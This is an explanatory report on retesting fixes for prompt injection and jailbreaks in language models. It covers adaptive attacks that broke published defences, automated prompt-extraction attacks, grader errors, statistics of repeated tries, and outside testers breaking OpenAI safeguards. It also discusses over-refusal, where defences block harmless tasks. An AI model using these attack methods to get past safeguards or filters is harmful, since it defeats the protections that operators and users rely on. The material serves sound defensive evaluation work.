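*RAISED* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, handles this problem well. The researchers turned an automated attacker on their own defence, but the attacker got no signal to tell better attempts from worse ones. They left those runs out of their results because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claimed only that the defence resists static attacks. This is equivalent to recording an ordinary retest as inconclusive.

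### Twelve defences, attacked again

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), argues that researchers testing language-model defences had forgotten the lessons of earlier work on image models. Some reused old lists of prompts, while others ran automated attacks without adapting them to the defence.

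The 12 defences took four approaches:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate filter to look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

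Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first used gradients, as in the image work. The second was a language model they trained to attack by rewarding it for progress. The third was a search program that used a language model to vary its best earlier attempts, and the fourth was people. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind they thought most likely to beat it, then checked the reported successes by hand in case the scoring software had counted failed attacks.

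The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The MetaSecAlign paper reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading material that contains injections, but the search program reached 96%. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker got past it every time. The trained attacker also succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in 98% of cases against RPO.

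For the other seven defences, the paper gives static and adaptive results on AgentDojo with several models. These are its figures for two of them:

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
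| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so the positive control failed. Anyone who added one of these defences and ran the same attack would have measured a 0% success rate, which would not have shown whether the defence worked.

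PIGuard did best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% with no defence. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless material will also block some attacks.

Some of the difference between the static and adaptive columns comes from the number of tries. The static attack is a single template, while in the adaptive search a scenario counts as broken if any of up to 800 tries works. The extra tries probably don't explain most of the difference, because when the search succeeded on Gemini, the median number of tries was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

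### What the human attackers did

The human study was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants weren't told whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. On 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, at least one participant succeeded on every scenario, while the program succeeded on 69%.

This comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined results of up to several hundred people against one run of the automated search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. So skilled individuals and the search performed about equally well, and the crowd did better than either.

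The competition also shows that whether a defence passes depends on what is counted. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of the submitted attacks worked, compared with 11.1% without it. MELON looks very good by that success rate, but it failed by the other measure because at least one attack worked. An operator who can block an account after a few failed attempts might reasonably care about the success rate, but one whose attackers can keep trying from new accounts should care about whether any attack can work.

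The success rates per submission are also noisy. On five of six models, attacks succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they'd had.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) summarises an earlier study of language models with similar results. Zhan and colleagues used adaptive attacks on eight published defences against prompt injection. All eight failed, with attack success rates above 50%.

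### Two measurements from 2026

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues at Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the University of Michigan published *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a test of nine configurations, one of which had no defence. They put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten attacks per round, learned from the replies, and made more than 20,000 attacks in total.

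After 25 rounds, most of the defences seemed to work fairly well. None had leaked everything, and the one that put security rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked in only 0.4% of cases, and never more than a fragment of its instructions. The researchers then continued the attacks for up to 500 rounds. The defence that screened users' messages was badly broken by round 39, and the one with rules at both ends lasted until round 277. In each case the attacker made little progress for a long time and then suddenly got nearly everything, so a tester who stopped early would have had no warning that the defence would fail.

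Only the two configurations with output filtering never leaked. An output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, which may be the count for each configuration, since six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

That result is weaker than it sounds because the filter blocked replies that contained exact pieces of the hidden text, and the scoring software counted only such replies as leaks. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret would have got past both, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge, so the zero follows partly from how they defined a leak.

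The paper also reports that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one did fairly well. When the researchers stacked all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, below the 0.30 scored for revealing a single secret, so none revealed a secret in a form the scoring could detect.

The paper's best advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt altogether. This is a fix in the ordinary sense because it removes the cause, since the model can't reveal a password it never receives.

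In a June 2026 paper, He and colleagues measured the gap between static and adaptive testing more directly. For each defence, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across defences, and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. On a Llama model, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

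They ran the static attacks on 420 cases but could afford to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. That could inflate the gap. A fairer way to use their data is to see how much each defence helped, compared with no defence, under each kind of test. These are the average success rates across all the attacks on Qwen3-4B:

| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
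|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

With no defence, the static and adaptive tests gave almost the same result, so the choice of test cases doesn't explain the results with defences in place. PIGuard appeared to stop about nine-tenths of the attacks in the static test but, on balance, stopped none in the adaptive one. Prompt Sandwiching looked much worse than PIGuard in the static test, but it halved the attack success rate in both. Someone using the static results to choose between them would have picked PIGuard, which did worse in the adaptive test.

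### Are the attackers too strong?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a powerful attacker. They allowed large amounts of computing power, and when testing filters they gave the search program the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often wouldn't have. They say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. A company could fairly reply that its attackers are less patient and know less.

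This objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence. The people in the competition had no confidence scores and didn't know which defence they faced, if any, yet collectively they broke every scenario. The search program beat MELON in 76% of cases without information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with that information.

Attackers don't need much skill to keep trying, either. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for an adaptive attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

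*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits jailbreak defences using prompts already in public circulation and assumes that the attacker doesn't know which defence is in place. If a defence fails that test, its authors can't object that the attacker was unrealistic.

### Defences that held

Some defences have done well in adaptive tests, and several of them enforce rules outside the model. Progent, for example, checks each action an agent attempts against a list of permitted actions. If the records assistant had no permission to email files to strangers, Progent would block the email even if the model followed the hidden instructions in the letter.

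Narisetty and colleagues tested the defence Progent with a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to it. They call this one small data point and warn that most defences of this kind have faced only static tests. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that another such system blocked 94% of static injections and 87% of adaptive ones. None of 12 adaptive attempts to authorise a forbidden action succeeded. That is a small sample, but the researchers also checked the rule against every possible case.

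Nasr and colleagues left out one group of outside defences, in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Their attacks were guaranteed to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios. The paper is therefore a poor guide to them. Nasr and colleagues also point out that such defences suit only some tasks. For example, an assistant that must read a letter to find out what the user needs can't plan everything in advance.

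Layering defences may also help. Munirathinam attacked one of his own detectors, and its detection rate fell from 19 out of 20 attacks to none. In a separate test, he adapted 20 attacks to another detector, which missed them all, but his full set of detectors caught every one. However, he had not adapted those attacks to the full set, and a real attacker facing it would have kept adjusting them.

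### PromptArmor and the quality of an adaptive test

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the best reported result for a defence that relies on a model. The system uses a second language model to find and delete injected instructions before the agent reads them. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of standard attacks from 54.5% to below 1% with most of the models tested. The researchers also ran an adaptive test, in which an automated tool developed attacks against the defended agent. The five best attack templates succeeded 0.34% of the time.

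Those five templates weren't very strong, though. Against an agent with no defence, they succeeded 37.0% of the time, less often than the standard attacks. When the same tool developed its attacks against the undefended agent instead, they succeeded 70.5% of the time. The tool may have made its attacks weaker to avoid detection, or it may have failed to find effective ones. The 0.34% result shows that PromptArmor resists this tool, but not much more.

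An adaptive attacker can always go back to the static attacks, so a competent one should do at least as well as they do. The adaptive attack used to test Progent did slightly worse than the static one. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which describes a defence against jailbreaks, reports that the system detected attacks better after an automated attacker had reworded them to avoid one of the system's components. The paper presents this as a sign of strength, but it could equally mean that the attacker was poor.

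A defence can pass a test because the model attacking it refuses to write attacks. In *MetaPI* (2026), a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because its safety training made it refuse. A company that tested its defence with such a model would partly be measuring the model's refusals rather than the strength of the defence.

*MetaPI* also tested PromptArmor, generating new attacks for each task and adapting them. It reports that PromptArmor, MELON, MetaSecAlign and a fourth defence, DRIFT, all fell short of their earlier results. None of the defences it tested combined strong security with good performance on ordinary tasks. This is a reason to doubt the 0.34%, although *MetaPI* used different tasks and a different model from PromptArmor's own test.

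He and colleagues, like the PromptArmor team, tested a defence they had built themselves. They report that adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9% of the time on one model and 3.8% on another, and that no single attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time. Their test was much harder than PromptArmor's because they used six kinds of attack, including one that had succeeded 57.5% of the time on the undefended model. But they still chose the attacks, and nobody yet knows how the defence would do against 500 strangers competing for prize money.

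### What would decide between these readings

Researchers could test the objection that test attackers are unrealistically strong by attacking each defence at several levels of access and reporting the success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries. The objection fails if someone who sees only the agent's replies can break the defence within 20 tries, but it is a good one if that takes thousands of tries and access to the filter's scores, at least for an operator who limits how often people can try. Records of real attacks on deployed systems would help even more, but few companies publish them.

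The deciding test for PromptArmor and He's defence is an attack by outsiders who have first shown they can beat the undefended system most of the time. The outsiders should also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because a defence can always reduce attack success to 0% by refusing everything.

Rules enforced outside the model need a harder test than they have had, with a capable model, skilled attackers who know the rules, and tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. If the rules hold under those conditions, an engineer could close some prompt-injection findings much as he closes a missing ownership check. The evidence already suggests fairly clearly that he can't do this when a defence depends on a model recognising an attack, and a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is a poor reason to close a finding.

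## How is a fix for a jailbreak or adversarial input retested?

Retesting an AI fix follows much the same order as retesting ordinary software, but the tester has to measure how often an attack succeeds, because a single refusal is weak evidence that the fix works. Suppose the tester finds a jailbreak that makes the records service's assistant write fraudulent letters to customers. The engineer trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a classifier that blocks harmful replies. He then tries the jailbreak a few times, and it fails each time.

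### Setting up the test

The tester first records exactly what she is testing: the model version, the classifier and the score at which it blocks a reply, the assistant's standing instructions and tools, and the setting for how random its replies are.

With randomness switched off, the model gives nearly the same reply to a prompt each time. This makes results easier to reproduce, but an occasional harmful reply may never appear. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) advise against testing only with randomness off if customers will use the model with it on.

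The retester also has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product. A finding about the product has to be retested on the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a jailbreak test of the model without the classifiers that normally surround it, which shows how well that one layer holds up. OpenAI also gave outside testers a connection that behaved like the product.

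As a positive control, she next runs the jailbreak 50 times on the unrepaired assistant, and it works 38 times. With a hosted model this may be impossible because the provider may have withdrawn the old version, so it is best to run the control before anyone deploys the fix.

### Replaying and adapting the attack

She then replays the jailbreak on the repaired assistant, asking for the same fraudulent letter 300 times. It never works.

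The engineer may have taught the model to refuse that letter and little else. So the red-teamer tries the same jailbreak with 40 other prohibited requests that he didn't use to make the fix. OpenAI similarly counted outside testers' attacks as universal jailbreaks only if they worked on several examples. Those that did went on to longer tests.

Next, she and a colleague try to adapt the jailbreak to the new defence, which may take only small changes. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a set of keyword rules that flagged 38.7% of attacks, but only 0.4% after trivial changes to how the attacks were written. Cleaning up the text before applying the rules raised the figure to 45.8% without flagging more harmless requests, so a failed retest can also point to a better fix.

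The testers need to state their budget in advance: how many people, hours and tries they have, and how much of the defence they can see. The budget can change the results considerably. When Nguyen and colleagues tested one small model, an attack that repeatedly reworded requests succeeded on 64% of them, and an attack that wrapped them in fiction succeeded on 32%. They then gave the fiction attack five tries instead of one, and cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one. With those budgets, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewording attack on 16%.

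Retest results also depend on who does the testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools as factors that can significantly change the findings. Two retests with the same budget may therefore produce different results, so the record should include who did each one.

### Checking the graders

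Thousands of replies are hard to read by hand, so testers usually grade them with software, and the choice of grader can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and graded the replies in three ways. One attack, which translated requests into languages that are rare in training data, had a 96.0% success rate when the grader looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model was used to check whether the reply gave specific, convincing help.

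The initial grader counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The researchers then read 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Graders can err in the other direction too. A third grader, a classifier trained on human preferences, found no successes for the fiction attack, while the language model found a 37.3% success rate. Nobody had checked the graders against human judgements, so the experiment can't show which was right in each case.

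A grader that misses harmful replies is more dangerous in a retest than one that flags harmless ones, because it makes a bad fix look good. The tester should read a sample of the replies the grader passed as well as those it flagged. She should be especially careful with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated graders are models themselves, so an attack may fool the grader instead of the defence.

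False alarms become more of a problem with more tries. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe replies. A person should confirm each reported attack success before the finding goes back to the engineer.

### Counting harmless requests that the fix blocks

An assistant that refuses everything would pass every test so far, so the tester also needs a set of harmless requests. Some should resemble the prohibited ones, such as a customer's request for help reporting a fraudulent letter. She runs them on the old and repaired versions and compares how many each refuses.

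Attack results alone can fail to show that a fix makes a model refuse more harmless tasks. *Enmo Safety* tested instructions that told models to be helpful when the system had detected no threat. Removing or rewording that advice did not significantly change the rate of unsafe behaviour, but refusals of harmless tasks rose by 4 to 28 percentage points across all four models tested. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

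OpenAI reports both sides for its models' answers about biology, measured without the surrounding classifiers:

| Model | Unsafe replies to the most severe requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

The newest model is far more useful to an ordinary biologist and slightly less safe, which OpenAI acknowledges. Reading only one column would give the wrong impression of the change.

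A small error rate can affect many legitimate users because attacks are usually rare. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests will block 90 attacks and 999 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless.

There is no general rule for how many wrongly blocked requests are too many. The owner should set a limit before the retest, because almost any number can seem acceptable once the attack has stopped working.

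These are the invented results for the records assistant:

| Test | Old version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Reported jailbreak, original request | Worked in 38 of 50 tries | Worked in 0 of 300 tries |
| Reported jailbreak, other prohibited requests | Worked on 29 of 40 | Worked on 6 of 40 |
| Adapted jailbreak, two testers for three days | Not needed | One way past, found after nine hours |
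| Harmless requests | Refused 4 of 400 | Refused 30 of 400 |

The finding would have been closed if the replay in the first row had been the only test. Because of the results in the next two rows, it goes back to the engineer, who also has a second problem to fix, shown in the last row.

### Repeating the test after a change

The tester has to repeat the retest whenever someone changes the model, the classifier or their settings. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and a cheaper model, Terra, use classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity as it writes. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, so a pass on one model is weak evidence that the fix works on the other.

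Saving old attacks makes repeating them less work. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that testers turn successful attacks into reproducible tests and add them to the suite that developers already run. But the saved attacks are still a static set. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red team that keeps past failures for retesting and also uses each result to choose its next attack. This red team found more failures than replaying a fixed set on every model with a comparison available.

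It makes sense to rerun the saved attacks after every change and to do new adaptive testing after larger changes, such as a new model.

### OpenAI's retest of a GPT-5.6 jailbreak

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the attacker has to get past the safeguards across hundreds of steps.

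| Jailbreak used? | Blocking | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 83.6% |
| Yes | Off | 83.0% |
| Yes | On, before further fixes | 10.0% |
| Yes | On, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability. Some jailbreaks impair a model so badly that it can no longer do difficult work. If this one had cut the score to 5% with blocking off, a low score with blocking on would have been weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

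The 83.0% is also the positive control for the next row. With blocking on, the same attack solved 10.0% of the tasks, so the safeguards stopped about seven-eighths of its successes, but 10.0% is still a high success rate for a universal jailbreak.

The last two rows show the retest. OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to strengthen the safeguards, ran the attack again, and measured 0%. Because both measurements used the same attack, the drop is good evidence that the further fixes worked against it.

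Blocking the original attack in a retest isn't evidence that the fix stops other attacks, since the engineers knew exactly which one they had to stop. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found other universal jailbreaks against the same model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

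The 0% doesn't show how many legitimate users the stronger safeguards block, either. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that this can get in the way of harmless work. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Anyone copying this design should add a set of harmless security tasks and also run the prohibited tasks with blocking on and no jailbreak. If the model also solved 10% of them from plain requests, the jailbreak would have added nothing.

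### What zero successes can show

A result of 0% may come from ten tries or ten thousand, and the number of tries determines what it rules out. The tester takes the formula for *n* independent failures in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and finds the largest success rate *p* for which it is still at least 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 tries without a success, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The replay on the records assistant therefore shows that the original attack probably works less than 1% of the time.

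A rate of 1% can still be far too high, because an attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If an attack still works on 1% of tries, a tester has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing it succeed at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. A tester who stops after 100 failed tries can't rule out a success rate of 3%, and at that rate an attacker who made another 100 tries would have a 95% chance of getting through.

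Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a test would miss a weakness altogether. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company. These are the chances that a test of each size finds no successes:

| True success rate | 250 tries | 520 tries | 2,100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
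| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to detect a failure that happens once in 100 tries, but it would usually miss one that happens once in 1,000. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks can support useful claims about common failures. For rare, catastrophic failures, the tester would need tens of thousands of tries or a different kind of evidence.

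### Why the tries are often not independent

Those formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely quite true of attacks on AI models.

The tester should record results for each prohibited request separately, because a jailbreak works more often on some requests than on others, and a single average hides the difference. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 1% of tries on average. If every request has a 1% chance, then 100 tries on each will succeed at least once for about 63% of the requests. But if one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the same number of tries will succeed for only 1% of them.

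Testers often write many attacks from the same few templates, and a defence that stops one attack will probably stop its near copies. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tries in each group and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a group. If 300 tries come in groups of 25 and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the tries carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3%. Kaur treats this correction as approximate and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

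Repeating the same request causes a similar problem. Anthropic's published test of its Claude 2 model sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, for 1,640 replies in all. Kaur points out that the company reported four prompts with a harmful reply, but not the total number of harmful replies. For one of those prompts, about half the replies were harmful. The share of prompts that produce a harmful reply is at most about 3%. Users receive individual replies, though, and nobody can calculate from the published figures what share of those are harmful.

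An adaptive attack completely violates the assumption that trials are independent. An expert who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has made one attempt at breaking the defence. A second independent attempt requires someone else to start again without her notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting the messages as separate trials.

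### How success grows with repeated tries

Attackers can automate their tries, so a tester who can run only 100 tries per request may want to estimate the success rate after 1,000. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied attacks that make many small random changes to a request. It found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of tries, and the researchers could use this pattern to forecast results from a tenth as many samples.

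*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines where that pattern comes from. For any one request with a fixed success rate, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. But some requests have much lower success rates than others. The easy ones succeed early and later progress depends on the hard ones, so the average chance of failure across requests shrinks much more slowly.

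Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They estimate how success rates vary between requests and summarise the growth in a number, *α*. If a share *S* of requests has fallen after *n* tries each, the forecast after *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *S*)(*n*/*N*)^*α*

For example, suppose 60% of requests have been jailbroken after 100 tries each. With an *α* of 0.4, about 84% will be jailbroken after 1,000 tries, and with an *α* of 0.1, about 68% will. If every request were equally easy to jailbreak, nearly all would be jailbroken after 1,000 tries. In their experiments, the forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

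They also found that the more dangerous attack on the first try may not be the more dangerous one after repeated tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, randomly changing the text succeeded less often than another attack at first, but overtook it by the fifteenth try. A tester who compares attacks after one try each may spend the rest of her budget on the less effective one.

Researchers disagree about how attack success grows with the number of tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that it doesn't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had seen growth speed up after many tries, which the paper suggests their small datasets could explain. A forecast also needs some successful attacks to work from, so it is least useful when a fix has stopped every attack in the test. It is better used to plan a larger test than to justify closing a finding.

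A harmful request can succeed without a jailbreak if someone repeats it enough. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, which refused all of them on the first try. After each request had been sent 100 times, the strictest grader counted a harmful reply to half of them, and one of the researchers, who read the replies informally, put the figure at about 42%. A retest should therefore send plain requests as many times as disguised ones, or it may credit the jailbreak with successes that come from repetition.

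### When to stop testing

Testers of ordinary software have the same difficulty. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) asks what assurance a long run of automated tests gives if it finds no bugs, and when it is safe to stop. One answer comes from ecology, where researchers use how often they still find new species to estimate how many they haven't yet seen.

*STADS* (2018) applies this to fuzzing by estimating the chance that the next input will make the program do something new. In one example, a simple estimate of that chance after 100 hours of fuzzing was about 2 in 100 million, so the tester could expect to run around 50 million more inputs before seeing new behaviour. She could then decide whether that was worth the computing time.

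The same idea could help with an AI model. Suppose 2,000 automated attacks have got past a defence in 12 distinct ways, four of which appeared only once. A standard estimate of the chance that the next attack finds a new way is 4/2,000, or 0.2%. At that rate, finding another would take about 500 more attacks, which is few enough to keep testing.

This works only while the attacker keeps searching in the same way. If no attack has succeeded, the estimate is zero even if the test was very short. An adaptive attacker can also learn for a long time without visible progress; Deep and colleagues broke one defence only at round 277. Setting the budget beforehand and using all of it is safer than stopping when attacks no longer seem to succeed. If the budget runs out while the testers are still discovering new ways around the fix, the finding should stay open.

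### Attacks that nobody has invented

The bound of 3/*n* applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the ones in the test, so no number of failed tries gives a bound for a kind of attack that wasn't among them. In Kaur's extreme case, all the harmful inputs lie in an area that the test almost never samples, so the test can find no harm even though nearly every input in real use causes it.

Nobody can draw a random sample of future jailbreaks, so more attempts can't prove that a fix will stop them. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

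### Image classifiers and certificates

The problem is partly solvable for image classifiers, because testers can define the attacks they care about mathematically. For the classifier that checks identity documents, they might let an attacker change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, which is often too little for a person to notice. They can then measure accuracy under that bounded change, which is the share of images that the classifier still gets right whatever change an attacker makes within the bound.

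Suppose she tests 1,000 scans and the classifier judges 950 correctly. For each of those 950, she searches for a permitted change that would make the classifier misjudge it, and she finds one for 350. That leaves 600 of the 1,000, so the measured accuracy under attack is 60%. This is an upper limit, because a better search might find such changes for some of the remaining 600. Some defences have disabled the usual search, so she should also check that hers still works on the repaired classifier.

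A mathematical certificate proves that no change to a particular image within the bound, including the changes she didn't try, can alter the classifier's answer. If she can certify 450 of the scans, and the classifier judges all 450 correctly, its true accuracy under attack is between 45% and 60%, because the other 150 scans that survived her search may or may not be safe.

Within its bound, the certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which ordinary testing can't do. But it doesn't cover tilting the card, adding a sticker or changing one pixel by 9 levels. It also guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a forged card that the classifier already accepts could be certified as accepted. Some methods give a guarantee that has a small, stated chance of being wrong. If the engineer retrains the classifier, the tester has to calculate new certificates.

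Language has no comparable measure of a small change, since one added word can reverse a request's meaning. *Lumos* (2025) instead calculates bounds on how often a model responds safely to attacks drawn at random from a defined set. Using 50 random jailbreaks for each of ten prompts, it found that the small model Qwen3-4B would respond safely at least 79% of the time to some prompts, and at most 21% of the time to three others. The bounds are useful for comparing prompts, but they don't apply to jailbreaks outside the set.

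### Reporting expert hours

Testers can't bound the success rate of unknown attacks, so they often also report how long skilled people took to find one that works. An operator can compare that time with how long an attacker might be willing to spend.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5's release in 2025, Davies describes two models that his team at UK AISI broke. The first took about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, and the second, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The team had broken every model it had tried, so a pass-or-fail result would have hidden the improvement.

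The time needed to break safeguards ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours between providers. It also varied within a single model, from about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests to about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A retest should therefore report the time for the kind of request in the finding, because a figure for the whole model could be misleading.

Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking, what they already know and what access they have. OpenAI let its outside testers for GPT-5.6 see classifier decisions and the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers can't see, so the time they took may understate how long a real attacker would need. Time can also drop to minutes for everyone else once somebody publishes the attack, and tools that automate attacks will make older figures less relevant.

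A team that fails to break the repaired system should report that result and the hours it spent. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the team can break. Kaur gives an invented example in which a team breaks 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. If a defence was equally likely to be weak or strong beforehand, the team's failure to break it lowers the chance that it is weak to 10%. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 tries, a fixed list could need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

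If the same team also broke 85% of strong defences, its failure to break a defence would leave a 40% chance that the defence was weak. The team could start to measure its ability by attacking the unrepaired assistant first. If it breaks that version in two hours and then fails to break the repaired one in 40, the owner learns much more than from the 40 hours alone.

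## What has happened when outsiders retested AI companies' fixes?

Between April and September 2026, outside testers attacked the safeguards of four of OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models. They got past the safeguards of three, and the companies made repairs each time. The companies have described these break-ins in some detail, but much less is public about whether the final repairs worked, and most of that comes from the companies.

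### The two government testers

Two public bodies do some of this testing: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to AISI, the two institutes agreed in 2024 to test advanced models together. Later that year they examined one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release.

OpenAI works with both institutes under voluntary agreements, and the work has included joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse. Both institutes count as independent verifiers, but when testing is voluntary, the company largely decides which version the testers get, how long they have it and how much of the defence they can see.

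### GPT-5.5: a fix that AISI couldn't check

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) describes AISI's test of the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak that got prohibited material from the model for every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step tasks.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards but doesn't list them. It could have changed the model's training or the conversation monitor. In the monitor, a fast classifier passes anything about cybersecurity to a second model, which blocks the most dangerous replies.

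AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards because of what OpenAI calls a configuration issue "in the version provided". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises AISI's own published account, which agrees with OpenAI that the issue prevented verification of the final version. The Decoder, however, places the issue in "the deployed version".

If only AISI's copy was faulty, the test failed, but customers may still have had a working fix. If the deployed version was faulty, customers may have been using improperly configured safeguards. OpenAI knows which copy it sent, so its wording is the better guide to which was faulty. In either case, AISI could not confirm that the fix worked.

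In a retest of ordinary software, this result would be inconclusive and the finding would stay open. OpenAI released the model.

AISI might have settled the question with a corrected copy and a few more days. It may have done the retest later without announcing it, but no post on its blog, which runs to late October 2026, has a retest in its title. OpenAI had a new flagship model eleven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, which would have made a retest of the old one less useful.

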